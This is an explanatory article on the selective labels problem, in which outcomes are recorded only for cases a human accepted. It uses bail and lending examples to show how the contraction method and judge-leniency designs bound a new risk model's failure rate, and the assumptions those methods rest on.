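# Selective Labels and Lenient Decision-Makers: Estimating the Failure Rate of a New Model from Human Decisions

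## When outcomes are recorded only for accepted cases

Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for cases that an earlier decision-maker accepted. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases the defendant before then. In machine learning, a "label" is the recorded outcome that a model is trained to predict and that analysts later use to check its predictions. Selective labels make it hard to estimate from old cases how often a new model's choices would end badly. The model would accept some people whom the bank or the judge turned away, and their files contain no outcome.

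Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, gave the problem its present name and proposed a way to work around it. Their approach relies on differences between human decision-makers, such as judges who release a larger share of defendants than others. Researchers have since built several methods on those differences to estimate or bound a new model's failure rate. Most of these methods treat the model as a black box, using its risk score for each case but not how it computes that score.

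### Bail as the standard case

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Judges make this choice millions of times a year, as Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) note in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. It depends on a prediction of whether the defendant, if released, would miss a court date or commit a new crime. A defendant in jail has no opportunity to do either, at least in the ways that courts count. Past bail decisions therefore censor the outcomes that risk-assessment tools are meant to predict. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) extends this point to any institution that screens people in or out.

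Six symbols are enough to describe the situation.

| Symbol | Meaning | In a bail case |
|---|---|---|
| X | recorded features | age, charge, criminal history |
| U | unobservables: facts that the human saw and used but the data do not record | how the defendant behaved in the courtroom |
| J | the decision-maker | the judge |
| D | 1 if the human accepts the case, otherwise 0 | 1 if the judge releases |
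| A | 1 if the model accepts the case, otherwise 0 | 1 if the model would release |
| Y | 1 if the case would fail once accepted, otherwise 0 | 1 if the defendant would commit misconduct when released |

Y describes what would happen if a defendant were released, so every defendant has a Y, including those in jail, but the records contain it only where D = 1. This notation also assumes that the outcome may depend on the decision, but not on whether a person or a program made it, or on the decisions in other people's cases. D'Amour (2025) spells out this assumption in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on a statistical framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues. If defendants behaved differently on learning that a computer had recommended their release, the outcomes of past releases would be a poor guide to the outcomes of releases the model recommends.

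### Acceptance rate and failure rate

A decision-maker's acceptance rate is the share of all assigned cases that they accept, P(D = 1). Their failure rate is the share of all assigned cases that they accept and that then end badly, P(D = 1, Y = 1). If a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 50, and 6 of those 50 commit misconduct, the judge's failure rate is 6%, even though 12% of the released defendants failed. Some studies call the 12% the failure rate instead.

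Neither rate alone shows how well a judge decides. A judge can reach a failure rate of zero by jailing everyone. Suppose a colleague sees 100 comparable defendants, releases 90 and has 9 failures. The colleague's failure rate is higher (9% against 6%), but a smaller share of the released defendants fail (10% against 12%). Which of the two judges did better depends on how bad it is to jail someone who would not have failed.

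Ben-Michael and colleagues make that dependence exact. Let a failure cost 1 and let the needless detention of a harmless defendant cost c. The average cost per case is then P(D = 1, Y = 1) + c · P(D = 0, Y = 0). The last term looks hopeless, since it counts people in jail who would have been fine. It can, however, be rewritten as P(Y = 0) − P(D = 1) + P(D = 1, Y = 1), and P(Y = 0) is the same for two judges with comparable caseloads, so it drops out of the comparison:

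difference in cost = (1 + c) × difference in failure rates − c × difference in acceptance rates.

Everything on the right-hand side is in the records. For the two judges above, the lenient judge's extra cost is 0.03 − 0.37c, because the 40 additional releases led to 3 more failures and 37 more people released without a failure. The lenient judge therefore has the lower total cost when c exceeds about one twelfth. D'Amour adds that the two costs often fall on different parties, as when a lender bears the cost of defaults and creditworthy applicants bear the cost of being refused.

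### Why a stricter model is easy to score

That calculation works for two humans who both decided real cases. A new model has decided none. Its failure rate, P(A = 1, Y = 1), splits into two parts:

P(A = 1, Y = 1) = P(A = 1, D = 1, Y = 1) + P(A = 1, D = 0, Y = 1).

An analyst can calculate the first part from the records, because it covers defendants whom the model would release and the judge did release. The second part covers the ambiguous cases, defendants whom the model would release but the judge did not. The records show only how many of these there are, so their contribution to the failure rate could be anything from zero, if none would have failed, to P(A = 1, D = 0), if all would have.

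D'Amour encountered this asymmetry as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending. When a loan officer had approved an application that the model would have refused, the company could check the repayment record to see which decision was right. It had no record to check for applications that the officer had refused and the model would have approved, because no loan had been made. The company could therefore see how many defaults a more cautious system would have avoided, but it couldn't use repayment records in the same way to see how many a more generous system would have added.

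If the human also accepted every case that the model accepts, the second part is zero and the records are enough to calculate the model's failure rate. "Stricter" must therefore mean that the model accepts only cases the human accepted, because a model with a lower acceptance rate than the judge may still accept many people whom the judge jailed.

### A thousand defendants with the same record

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files, showing the same age, charge and history. In court, 500 of them show a warning sign that nobody writes down. If released, 40% of those 500 would fail, compared with 10% of the other 500. The judge notices the sign and releases only the defendants without it.

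| | Defendants | Would fail if released | Released | Failures on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning sign | 500 | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| Warning sign | 500 | 200 | 0 | none |
| All | 1,000 | 250 | 500 | 50 |

Among the labelled cases, 10% failed, but the true risk for a person with this file is 25%. A model that uses only X gives all 1,000 people the same score, which will be 10% if it learned from the labels. If the model releases all of them, an analyst who evaluates it on the labelled cases will expect 100 failures, but 250 will happen. The judge's failure rate is 5%, or 50 out of 1,000.

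The estimate is also too low for a more cautious model. Suppose the model releases only 300 of the 1,000, well below the judge's 50% acceptance rate. Because the files are identical, its picks are random with respect to the warning sign, and on average 150 of the 300 will carry it. The failure rate in the labels implies 30 failures, but the actual average is 75, with 60 among those who carry the sign and 15 among those who don't.

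Collecting more cases of the same kind does not help. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) states that as the sample grows, a model's error on labelled cases converges to its error among accepted people, P(error | D = 1), which generally differs from its error in the whole population. Increasing the sample from a thousand defendants to a million would only make the analyst more certain of the 10% estimate.

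The mistake can also run in the other direction, if human decision-makers reject people who are safe. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) connect this with regulation in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. The European Union's AI Act requires appropriate accuracy from high-risk systems, and a developer who measures accuracy only on observed outcomes may overstate it where it matters most, for instance if the people whom judges denied bail would not have reoffended.

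### Reweighting and imputing on recorded features

Statisticians have two standard repairs for missing outcomes, and in this example both return 10%.

Reweighting makes each labelled case stand in for similar unlabelled ones. An analyst estimates the chance of release given the recorded features, P(D = 1 | X), and weights each released defendant by the inverse of that chance. In this example, all defendants have the same recorded features and half were released, so the chance is 0.5 and the weight is 2. The 500 released defendants now represent 1,000, and their 50 failures represent 100, so the estimated failure rate is 100 out of 1,000.

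Imputation fills in the missing outcomes with predictions. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes the version that credit analysts use, which fits a model to the accepted cases and uses its predicted risk in place of each missing label. The predicted risk for this file is 10%, so the 500 jailed defendants add 50 predicted failures, and the total again comes to 100. In fact, 200 of the jailed defendants would have failed. A more flexible model would make the same prediction, because the error comes from training only on accepted cases.

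Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. For people with the same X,

odds of failure among the released = odds of failure overall × P(D = 1 | X, Y = 1) / P(D = 1 | X, Y = 0).

The last factor is the release rate among people who would fail divided by the release rate among people who would not. The judge releases 50 of the 250 who would fail (20%) and 450 of the 750 who would not (60%), so the factor is one third. It lowers the odds of failure from 1 to 3 overall to 1 to 9 among those released, which is a failure rate of 10%. The better a judge is at reading what the file leaves out, the further the observed failure rate falls below the true one. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) derives a relation of the same form for medical tests, where the bias is usually in the opposite direction. Doctors test the patients who worry them, so hidden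 disease is more common among tested patients than among untested ones with the same recorded data.

### Three difficulties that often arrive together

**Selection on recorded features.** Suppose the court clerk does enter the warning sign in the file, and the judge releases 450 of the 500 defendants without it and 50 of the 500 with it. The labels now contain 45 + 20 = 65 failures among 500 people, or 13%, still far below the true rate of 25%. This time reweighting corrects the estimate, because the released defendants are unrepresentative only in ways recorded in the file. Weighting the defendants without the sign by 1/0.9 and those with it by 10 gives 50 + 200 = 250 failures out of 1,000. Statisticians call such outcomes "missing at random", although the judge did not choose at random. The term means that once X is known, whether the outcome is on record gives no further information about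 what the outcome would be.

**Selection on unobservables** occurs when the decision-maker uses information that predicts failure but is missing from the data, as the judge did in the original example. The outcomes are then "missing not at random". Human discretion usually causes this, even in institutions that run on formulas. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), a study of credit scoring, gives the example of an applicant with a court judgment for debt, whom staff may reject manually even though the scorecard would accept the application. If the data omit the reason for the override, weighting the sample on the remaining features will not correct the bias. An analyst also cannot rule out this kind of selection from the accepted cases alone.

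Weighting fails for cases that nobody accepts, because a case with no chance of acceptance would need a weight of one divided by zero. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that this can happen even without unobservables. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. Any prediction of how such a group would behave if released is extrapolated from other people. A very small chance of acceptance is nearly as bad. If judges release one in a thousand defendants of some type, each released person stands in for a thousand, and the estimate depends heavily on how that person behaves. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, expect this problem wherever people decide by sharp thresholds, as when a patient either has the symptoms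 that warrant a test or does not.

A model can create the same gap when it makes the decisions and its developers retrain it on the results. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which each deployed model accepts only applicants of one type. The retraining data never include outcomes for the other applicants, and the resulting model can be arbitrarily far from the one that outcomes for all applicants would have produced.

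The thousand-defendant example combines two of the difficulties. The warning sign was not recorded, and the judge never releases anyone who has it. If the clerk had recorded the sign and the judge had made the same decisions, the analyst would know which defendants had it but would still have no outcome for any of them.

### Older forms of the problem

The term "selective labels" is recent, but economists, lenders and doctors ran into the problem long before machine learning researchers did. Economists call it sample selection. Liu and colleagues trace their work to James Heckman's 1979 treatment of it and to Charles Manski's from 1989. A textbook case is wages, which surveys can record only for people who have jobs. Heckman modeled the selection along with the outcome. Manski asked what range of answers remains possible if one assumes little or nothing about the missing cases, and the bounds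 that researchers now compute for selective labels come from his approach.

Credit analysts use the term reject inference for estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines data from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications for consumer credit. Of those borrowers, 169 defaulted, which is 4.2% of the accepted and 1.7% of all applicants. If the bank had accepted everyone, its failure rate could have been anywhere from 1.7% to 60.8% based on the records alone, depending on how many of the other 5,780 would have defaulted. An analysis from 2013 applied a statistical correction for the missing repayments. The newer paper, which shares an author with that analysis, concludes that the data do not identify the quantity the correction was meant to adjust for. The re-examination also found two errors in the data preparation,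 but careless technique did not cause the identification problem.

In medicine this problem is called verification bias, and Schubert and colleagues cite work on it from 1978 and 1983. Doctors confirm a diagnosis with a definitive test only in patients who already look ill, which distorts any estimate of how accurate an earlier, cheaper test is. Many medical datasets also record untested patients as healthy. Chang and Wiens study what happens when doctors also test some groups less readily than others, as they do with women and heart disease. A model trained on such data may recommend those groups for testing less often, so the gap in testing continues. In the bail example, recording untested cases this way would mean counting all 500 jailed defendants as people who would have behaved, which would put the risk at 5%. That is the judge's correct failure rate, since a jailed defendant adds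 no failure to the judge's record, but it is a worse estimate of what would happen on release than the 10% from the labels.

### A second judge

One judge's records cannot show what the people that judge jailed would have done if released, but a colleague's records might. Chen and colleagues state the idea behind this whole family of methods: a person whose outcome is missing under one decision-maker might have had a recorded outcome under another.

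Suppose the court had randomly divided the thousand defendants between the judge in the example and a colleague who releases everyone. The colleague receives about 500 people, half of them with the warning sign, and about 125 of the 500 fail. This gives the true failure rate of 25%, even if nobody recorded the sign. Comparing the two judges also gives the risk of the people whom the stricter one jails. From the strict judge to the lenient one, releases rise from 50% to 100% of the defendants assigned to each, and failures rise from 5% to 25%. The additional 50 points of releases bring 20 points of failures, so the people whom only the lenient judge would release fail 40% of the time.

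The calculation requires that random assignment gave both judges similar defendants, and it is this simple only because the colleague released everyone. If the most lenient judge in a court releases 85% of defendants, the outcomes for the other 15% are unknown. An analyst can then either limit the comparison to models that release a smaller share of defendants than that judge, as Lakkaraju and colleagues do in a procedure they call contraction, or make further assumptions about the people whom even the most lenient judge keeps in jail.

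## Contraction: estimating a model's failure rate from the most lenient decision-maker

A judge who releases 90% of defendants leaves outcome data for nearly the whole caseload. Contraction uses this data to estimate the failure rate of a stricter model. The analyst starts with the people this judge released and removes those with the highest risk scores until the share of the caseload left equals the share the model is meant to release. The analyst then counts the failures among those who remain. The name refers to this shrinking of the released group.

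Every failure in the count happened, so the analyst never has to predict how a jailed defendant would have behaved. *The Selective Labels Problem* presents this as a way to compare models with people "without resorting to counterfactual inference", meaning without estimating the results of decisions that nobody made. Only the order of the model's risk scores matters, so two models that rank defendants identically get the same estimate, even if one gives everybody half the risk that the other does.

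### The procedure step by step

Let N be the number of cases the most lenient decision-maker decided, R the number they accepted, and r the acceptance rate at which the analyst wants to test the model.

1. Calculate every decision-maker's acceptance rate and pick the person with the highest, called q.
2. Take the R cases that q accepted. All of them have recorded outcomes.
3. Sort these cases by the model's risk score, with the riskiest at the top.
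4. Remove the top k cases, where k = (1 − r)N − (N − R).
5. Count the failures among the cases that remain and divide by N.

A model with acceptance rate r would turn away (1 − r)N of q's cases. Since q already turned away N − R of them, the analyst removes only the difference in step 4, R − rN, which leaves rN cases.

Suppose q saw 1,000 defendants and released 900, and the analyst wants to estimate the model's failure rate at an acceptance rate of 70%. At that rate, the model would jail 300 defendants. Because q already jailed 100, the analyst removes the 200 released defendants with the highest risk scores. If 56 of the remaining 700 failed, the estimated failure rate is 56 divided by q's whole caseload of 1,000, or 5.6%.

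The analyst can repeat this for any r up to q's own acceptance rate. At r = 0.95, the formula gives k = −50. The model would release 950 people, but only 900 have recorded outcomes, so at least 50 of its releases would have to be people q jailed. Because contraction only removes cases from q's record, it cannot simulate a more lenient decision-maker. If the most lenient person in a field accepts half of all cases, contraction cannot estimate the failure rate of a model that would accept 60%.

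### Comparing the model with a human

To judge whether an estimate of 5.6% is low, we can compare it with the failure rate of a human who also accepts 70% of cases. Suppose another judge in the same court releases 70% of defendants, and 72 of every 1,000 defendants in that judge's caseload are released and then fail, a failure rate of 7.2%.

When one judge released more people than another, comparing them required weighing the two kinds of mistake against each other. At equal acceptance rates, only the failure-rate term remains in the formula. The difference here is (1 + c) × (0.056 − 0.072) = −0.016(1 + c), where c is again the relative harm of a needless detention, and it is negative for any positive c. If the estimate is right, the model is better for anyone who regards both kinds of mistake as harmful, however harmful they consider each one.

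*The Selective Labels Problem* treats this comparison as a contribution separate from contraction. The metric is the failure rate a model would have at a given acceptance rate, which contraction computes. Other methods can try to estimate the same rate, so their estimates can be compared with those from contraction.

### What contraction measures exactly

The 5.6% in the example is the exact failure rate, on these 1,000 cases, of a procedure in which q decides first and a program then jails the 200 released defendants with the highest model scores. The 700 defendants who remain free are the same 700 that contraction leaves. Their outcomes are all on record, so the calculation involves no guesswork, provided that q would not release defendants more freely knowing that a program would check the releases.

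A model working alone would select a somewhat different group, because it would rank all 1,000 defendants, including those q jailed, and release the 700 with the lowest scores. Some of those released might be people q jailed, and only these cases can make the model's true failure rate on q's caseload differ from the contraction estimate.

The analyst can find out how many of them there are. D'Amour draws a useful distinction here between human decisions and those of a program. Nobody can ask a judge to decide an old case again under different conditions and observe the answer, but an analyst can run a program on any old file, including the file of someone who was never released. D'Amour calls a system with this property backtestable. Suppose, then, that the model scores all of q's cases and the results look like this:

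| | q released | q jailed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's 700 lowest scores | 670 | 30 | 700 |
| Model's 300 highest scores | 230 | 70 | 300 |
| All | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The model alone would release the 670 and the 30. Contraction keeps the 670 but has no outcomes for the 30, so it replaces them with the next 30 people on the list of those whom q released. These are the people who remain after contraction removes 200 of the 230 in the second row. By the model's ranking, every replacement is at least as risky as every person replaced.

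### How far off the estimate can be

The general formula follows from the same table. Let m be the number of ambiguous cases, s the failures among the people whom both q and the model would release, b the failures among the m replacements, and f the unknown number of ambiguous cases that would have failed. Then

contraction estimate = (s + b) / N,

true failure rate = (s + f) / N,

error = (b − f) / N.

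The shared failures cancel out. Since b and f each lie between 0 and m, the error is at most m/N in either direction. In the example, this is 30/1,000, or 3 percentage points.

We can be more precise because b is known from the records. If 6 of the 30 replacements failed, then s is 50. The true rate is therefore between 50/1,000 (5.0%), if none of the ambiguous defendants failed, and 80/1,000 (8.0%), if all of them did. The estimate of 5.6% can be at most 0.6 percentage points too high but up to 2.4 too low, because the ambiguous defendants could have had at most 6 fewer failures than the replacements but up to 24 more.

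An analyst who reports only the 5.6% is in effect assuming that f equals b, meaning that 6 of the 30 jailed people would have failed. Contraction doesn't predict any individual's outcome, but using it to estimate what the model would do alone still requires the two groups to have the same number of failures. Reporting m and b alongside the estimate shows how much it depends on this assumption.

In this example, the human judge's failure rate of 7.2% is above the estimate but inside the interval from 5.0% to 8.0%, so the records alone do not prove that the model is better. The model has 50 + f failures, so it matches the judge's 72 only if f is 22. That is 73% of the ambiguous defendants, whereas only 20% of their replacements failed. For the judge to be better, q must have been extremely good at picking out dangerous people among those with low scores. If there were 10 ambiguous cases instead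 of 30, with the same 50 failures in the shared group, the upper limit would be 6.0%, and the model would have a lower failure rate than the judge however many of the ambiguous defendants failed.

D'Amour gives the corresponding result for total cost. When an analyst compares a model with one human system, the range of possible cost differences has the width

(1 + c) × P(A = 1, D = 0).

The probability is the share of ambiguous cases, 0.03 in the example. The factor is 1 + c because an ambiguous defendant who fails adds a loss of 1, while one who behaves avoids the loss c of a needless detention. If c is 0.5, the width is 1.5 × 0.03 = 0.045. D'Amour interprets contraction as a way to bound a model's performance by comparing it with the most permissive human system available, and notes that combining the records of two systems can give a narrower range.

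### The role of agreement between q and the model

The share of ambiguous cases has two parts:

m/N = (1 − q's acceptance rate) × (share of q's rejections that the model would accept).

In the example this is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03. The procedure uses the most lenient person available because that keeps the first factor, the share of defendants jailed, as small as possible. If q had released only 60% of defendants, and a model tested at a 50% release rate would still release 30% of the people q jailed, the ambiguous cases would make up 12% of the caseload, and the possible error would be four times as large.

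The second factor measures only disagreement about people whom q jailed. The estimate is exact when m is zero, which requires only that the model would also jail everyone whom q jailed. The model may order the others completely differently from q. If m is zero, a model tested at 70% can disagree with q about 200 people whom q released and the estimate will still be exact, because those people's outcomes were observed.

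If the model's scores were unrelated to q's decisions, m would be about 70, because about 70% of the 100 people q jailed would be among the 700 with the lowest scores. A count of 30 therefore shows that the scores and q's decisions share a good deal of information about risk, or at least about what makes q jail people. A count near 70 is a warning sign even if the estimated failure rate looks good, because the scores, q's decisions, or both may have little to do with risk.

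Both the number of ambiguous cases and the estimate depend on the acceptance rate at which the analyst tests the model. The table below continues the example with invented but consistent figures. The last column shows the range of possible results, from none of the ambiguous defendants failing to all of them failing.

| Acceptance rate r | Cases removed | Ambiguous cases m | Contraction estimate | Possible failure rate |
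|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 60 | 12.0% | 9.6% to 15.6% |
| 0.80 | 100 | 45 | 8.3% | 7.0% to 11.5% |
| 0.70 | 200 | 30 | 5.6% | 5.0% to 8.0% |
| 0.60 | 300 | 18 | 3.6% | 3.3% to 5.1% |
| 0.50 | 400 | 10 | 2.2% | 2.1% to 3.1% |

In the first row, where r = 0.90, the analyst removes nobody, so the estimate is q's own failure rate, 12.0%. It would be the same for an excellent model and for one that assigned scores at random. At that acceptance rate, the model differs from q only on the ambiguous cases and the 60 people whom the model would jail in their place, and contraction doesn't separate them. Slightly below 0.90, the estimate still mostly reflects q's choices, and the model's ranking determines more of the result as r falls further.

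The range is also narrower at lower acceptance rates, because fewer of the people q jailed have scores low enough for the model to accept them. It is 6 points wide at r = 0.90 and 1 point wide at r = 0.50. Contraction therefore works best for models much stricter than the most lenient human. A court or lender may not want such a strict model, especially if it is considering a model in order to accept more people.

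### Unobservables and the direction of the error

*The Selective Labels Problem* describes its evaluation method as robust to unobservables. The earlier example of a thousand defendants with identical files shows how far that is true. A strict judge jailed the 500 who showed an unrecorded warning sign and had a 40% risk, and released the other 500, who had a 10% risk.

Suppose a lenient judge handles the same thousand people, releasing all 500 without the sign and 400 of the 500 with it. Everyone's file is identical, so the model gives everyone the same score and the analyst breaks ties at random. The lenient judge's 900 releases contain 50 + 160 = 210 failures. Contraction to r = 0.70 removes 200 of the 900 at random and leaves 163 failures on average, an estimate of 16.3%. The true failure rate of a model that releases 700 of the thousand at random is 17.5%. An analyst who relied on the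 strict judge's labels would have expected 7.0%.

The error falls from 10.5 points to 1.2 even though nobody recorded the sign. Defendants with the sign appear in nearly their true proportion among the people the lenient judge released, and their failures are counted whether or not the analyst knows why they failed. The remaining error comes from the lenient judge's own 100 rejections. On average, the model would release 70 of those people, of whom 28 would fail. Their 70 replacements produce only about 16 failures, so the estimate is about 12 failures too low.

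In this example the estimate is too low because the judge had a good reason to jail the people in question. By construction, ambiguous defendants have lower risk scores than the people who replace them. If q jailed them for reasons unrelated to risk, and the scores carry some information, they would fail less often than their replacements and the estimate would be too high. The estimate is too low when q's private information about the ambiguous defendants outweighs the difference in scores. An analyst cannot tell from q's records whether the estimate is too high or too low, because the ambiguous defendants' outcomes are missing.

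Unobservables still affect the result despite its robustness, but only through the m ambiguous cases. When q accepts nearly everyone, there are so few of these cases that even a severe bias among them changes the total little.

### The size of q's caseload

Contraction discards most of the data, because a court may have fifty judges and fifty thousand defendants but the estimate uses only one judge's cases. With 1,000 cases, an estimate of 5.6% has a standard error of about 0.7 points from chance alone, which gives a 95% margin of about 1.4 points either way. With 100 cases, the margin would be about 4.5 points, making the estimate nearly useless for choosing between 5.6% and 7.2%. With 10,000 cases, it would be less than half a point.

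A larger caseload reduces only the sampling error. If q decides ten times as many cases in the same way, m grows from 30 to 300 and m/N stays at 3%. To allow for both sources of uncertainty, an analyst can add a sampling margin to each end of the range, which in the example widens it from 5.0%–8.0% to about 3.6%–9.7%.

Choosing q by the highest observed acceptance rate can also mislead when caseloads are small. A substitute judge who heard 20 cases and released all 20 would rank first and leave no ambiguous cases. The estimate would look free of error, but it would rest on only 20 people. Even when every judge has a larger caseload, luck can make one look more lenient than the others. Suppose fifty judges all release 80% of defendants in the long run and each hears 100 cases. Their observed rates will vary by about 4 points around 80%, and the highest will typically be near 89%. If that judge's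 rate is high because an unusually large number of the cases were easy, the failure rate in that caseload will also be unusually low.

Analysts can reduce the problem by identifying the lenient judge on one part of the data and computing the estimate on another. They can also merge several lenient judges into one group and treat it as q, as Kleinberg and colleagues did in their study of bail in New York City. The merged group has more cases but a lower acceptance rate than its most lenient member, so merging reduces sampling error but leaves more ambiguous cases and lowers the maximum r.

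Keeping the training data separate from the test data matters even more. In the running example, q released 900 people, 120 of whom failed. If the developers had trained the model on these outcomes and it had memorized them, the 120 failures would have the highest scores. Contraction to r = 0.70 removes 200 people, so it would remove all 120 failures and return an estimate of zero, even if the model were worthless on new defendants. Contraction must therefore use only cases outside the model's training data, which again reduces the number available from q.

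### Tests on simulated and real data

Researchers cannot check a contraction estimate against the true failure rate using ordinary records, because those records lack the outcomes of people who were never released. They can check it with simulated data. They generate an outcome for every case, let artificial decision-makers accept some cases, hide the outcomes of the others, and compare the estimate with the failure rate calculated from the full data. *The Selective Labels Problem* reports that contraction produced accurate estimates in such experiments.

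A simple artificial court shows what lies behind a result like this. Give every defendant a recorded risk factor X and an unrecorded one U, both drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the probability of failure on release be 1/(1 + e^−(X + U)). The most lenient judge sees both factors and jails the 10% of defendants with the highest sum. The model sees only X, and the analyst tests it at an acceptance rate of 70%. In a very large population, sampling error disappears and integration gives the remaining quantities:

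| | Result |
|---|---|
| True failure rate of the model | 28.5% |
| Contraction estimate | 27.9% |
| Estimate from the released cases of a judge who accepts 50% | about 19% |
| Ambiguous cases, as a share of the caseload | 1.7% |

The third row shows the ordinary estimate from the stricter judge's labels, which takes the failure rate among the defendants whom both that judge and the model would release and applies it to all 70% whom the model would release. This estimate is more than 9 points too low because the judge has already jailed most of the people with high U.

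Contraction's estimate is off by a little over half a percentage point. About 90% of the ambiguous defendants would fail, compared with 58% of their replacements, so contraction is wrong to implicitly assume that the two groups fail equally often. The estimate is still close because so few defendants are ambiguous. If the model's scores had been unrelated to the judge's decisions, the ambiguous share would have been 7%.

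Much of this success is due to the design of the artificial court. Its most lenient judge releases 90% of defendants, X influences the judge as strongly as U does, and the caseload is unlimited. If the judge released fewer defendants or had more private information, there would be more ambiguous cases and the possible error would be larger. A good result in one simulation therefore applies to a real court only to the extent that the court resembles the simulation in these respects. An analyst can check q's acceptance rate and the number of ambiguous cases directly in the data.

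*The Selective Labels Problem* also uses its metric to compare human decisions with a model's predictions on real data from criminal justice, health care and insurance. These applications show that the comparison is possible in fields with quite different decisions. They are weaker evidence of contraction's accuracy than the simulations, because no one knows what the model's failure rate would have been in each field. When an estimate from real records favors a model over human decision-makers, its credibility depends on the number of ambiguous cases and on how cases reached the decision-makers.

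## What the method assumes about the decision-makers

In the running example, the most lenient judge, q, released 900 of 1,000 defendants, and the model's failure rate on q's cases was between 5.0% and 8.0%. That range uses only q's files, so it would be just as valid if the court had sent q only shoplifters, or if q had decided by tossing a coin. It does require that the records are correct and that a defendant behaves the same way whether a person or a program orders the release, which the definition of Y already assumes.

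Most people who commission such an estimate want to know something else, such as how the model would perform on next year's defendants or whether it would outperform another judge. Answering those questions requires assumptions about how the court assigns cases and how its judges decide them.

| Claim | Assumptions beyond correct records |
|---|---|
| The model's failure rate on q's own cases lies within a stated range | None |
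| The range also applies to the court's other cases | Random assignment; outcomes that depend on the decision and not on who made it |
| The model does better or worse than a stricter human | Random assignment; outcomes that depend on the decision and not on who made it |
| A risk score trained on lenient judges' releases is accurate for people whom strict judges released | Both of the above, and about equally good use of unobservables by lenient and strict judges |
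| The people whom q rejected would fail at a particular rate | Random assignment and outcomes that depend only on the decision, usually with shared ranking |

### How cases reach the judges

The contraction estimate of the model's failure rate was 5.6%, while a human judge with the same acceptance rate had a failure rate of 7.2%. Suppose that judge works nights and sees more serious arrests. If the same release policy would produce nine failures in the night cases for every seven in q's caseload, a model that fails at 5.6% on q's cases would fail at 7.2% on the night cases. The model's whole advantage would then come from the difference in caseloads.

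Random assignment ensures that no judge systematically receives people who are more dangerous than their files suggest. In the notation used here, J must be independent of U and Y once X is known. Courts and agencies seldom assign cases at random across all their staff, but many have rules that come close to random assignment within a small group. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2026) describes the US patent office, which first sends each application to a group of specialist examiners. Some groups then use the last digit of the application's serial number to pick the examiner, and others give each new application to whoever is free. Neither rule depends on an application's merits, so an analyst can compare examiners who worked in the same group in the same year. Comparing examiners from different groups would confuse differences in leniency with differences in the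 kind of technology they review.

The same problem affects the choice of q. A judge who releases 88% of defendants is strict in a court that averages 92%, while one who releases 80% is lenient in a court that averages 70%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call a judge's difference from the local average "relative leniency". Contraction needs a q with a high absolute acceptance rate, but the human in the comparison must draw cases from the same pool as q.

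Analysts check random assignment with a balance test. They compare the average of a feature fixed before a case reached the judge, such as the number of prior arrests, across judges within the same court and period. Differences larger than chance would produce indicate that the cases were not randomly assigned. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues ran such a test on 32,514 first-time patent applications from startups. One of eight features showed a statistically significant imbalance at the 5% level, and none did at the 1% level. One imbalance is unremarkable, since eight independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time.

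A balance test can detect imbalances only in recorded information. If a clerk sends visibly agitated defendants to the most experienced judge, the judges' caseloads may match on age, charge and criminal history but still differ in risk.

### Outcomes that depend only on the decision

Economists treat the assignment of a judge as an instrument, meaning that it changes the decision, is unrelated to the case's risk, and affects the recorded outcome only through the decision. They call the last condition the exclusion restriction. Chen and colleagues point out that it holds automatically for selective labels, because the decision and the true outcome together determine the recorded outcome. But that argument depends on each person having one true outcome, whoever makes the decision.

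Judges can break that assumption by releasing people on different terms. Suppose q's court telephones defendants before each hearing, and the calls prevent a quarter of the failures that would otherwise occur. Without the calls, the 56 failures behind the 5.6% estimate would have been about 75, or 7.5%, which is worse than the stricter judge's 7.2%. An analyst who didn't know about the calls would credit the model with their effect. The problem is wider in sentencing, where a judge may combine prison, fines and community service in one decision. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) warns that the exclusion restriction can fail if the data omit some of these penalties.

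Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest looking for such side effects with another balance test, on what happens after assignment. For patents, they propose testing the speed of the review, since a quick decision may help a startup whether or not the patent is granted. In a bail court, the analyst could compare the time from release to trial, because a defendant who waits longer has more opportunity to miss a hearing or be arrested again. This test, too, can only use recorded data.

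### Training on lenient judges' releases

Contraction takes the model's scores as given, and the bounds hold even if the scores are poor. An analyst needs a further assumption to apply predictions learned from lenient judges' releases to other judges' defendants.

In the earlier example, a thousand people had identical files, and half of them showed an unrecorded warning sign. The lenient judge released 900 of the thousand and 210 failed, so a model trained on these releases predicts a 23% risk for everyone. Two strict judges might each release 500 of the same thousand. If the first ignores the sign, 25% of those released fail. If the second jails everyone who shows it, only 10% fail. The 23% prediction is about right for the first judge but more than twice the actual rate for the second. Someone who relied on it would expect jailing another 100 of the people the second judge released to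 prevent 23 failures, but it would prevent about 10.

The method assumes that lenient and strict judges make about equally good use of information missing from the case file. Even equal skill may not be enough if the strict judges' additional detentions are all for unrecorded reasons, because the people they release have then been screened more heavily on those unrecorded factors. The predictions carry over best when strict judges differ mainly in how they treat recorded features, for instance by jailing more people on a particular charge. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for differences of this kind in their bail data.

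### Shared ranking

Much of the literature on lenient judges relies on a stronger assumption, which economists call monotonicity and which Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist introduced in 1994. If Judge A would release even one defendant whom Judge B would jail, then A would also release everyone whom B would release. With many judges, this means that the defendants a judge would release include everyone a stricter judge would release.

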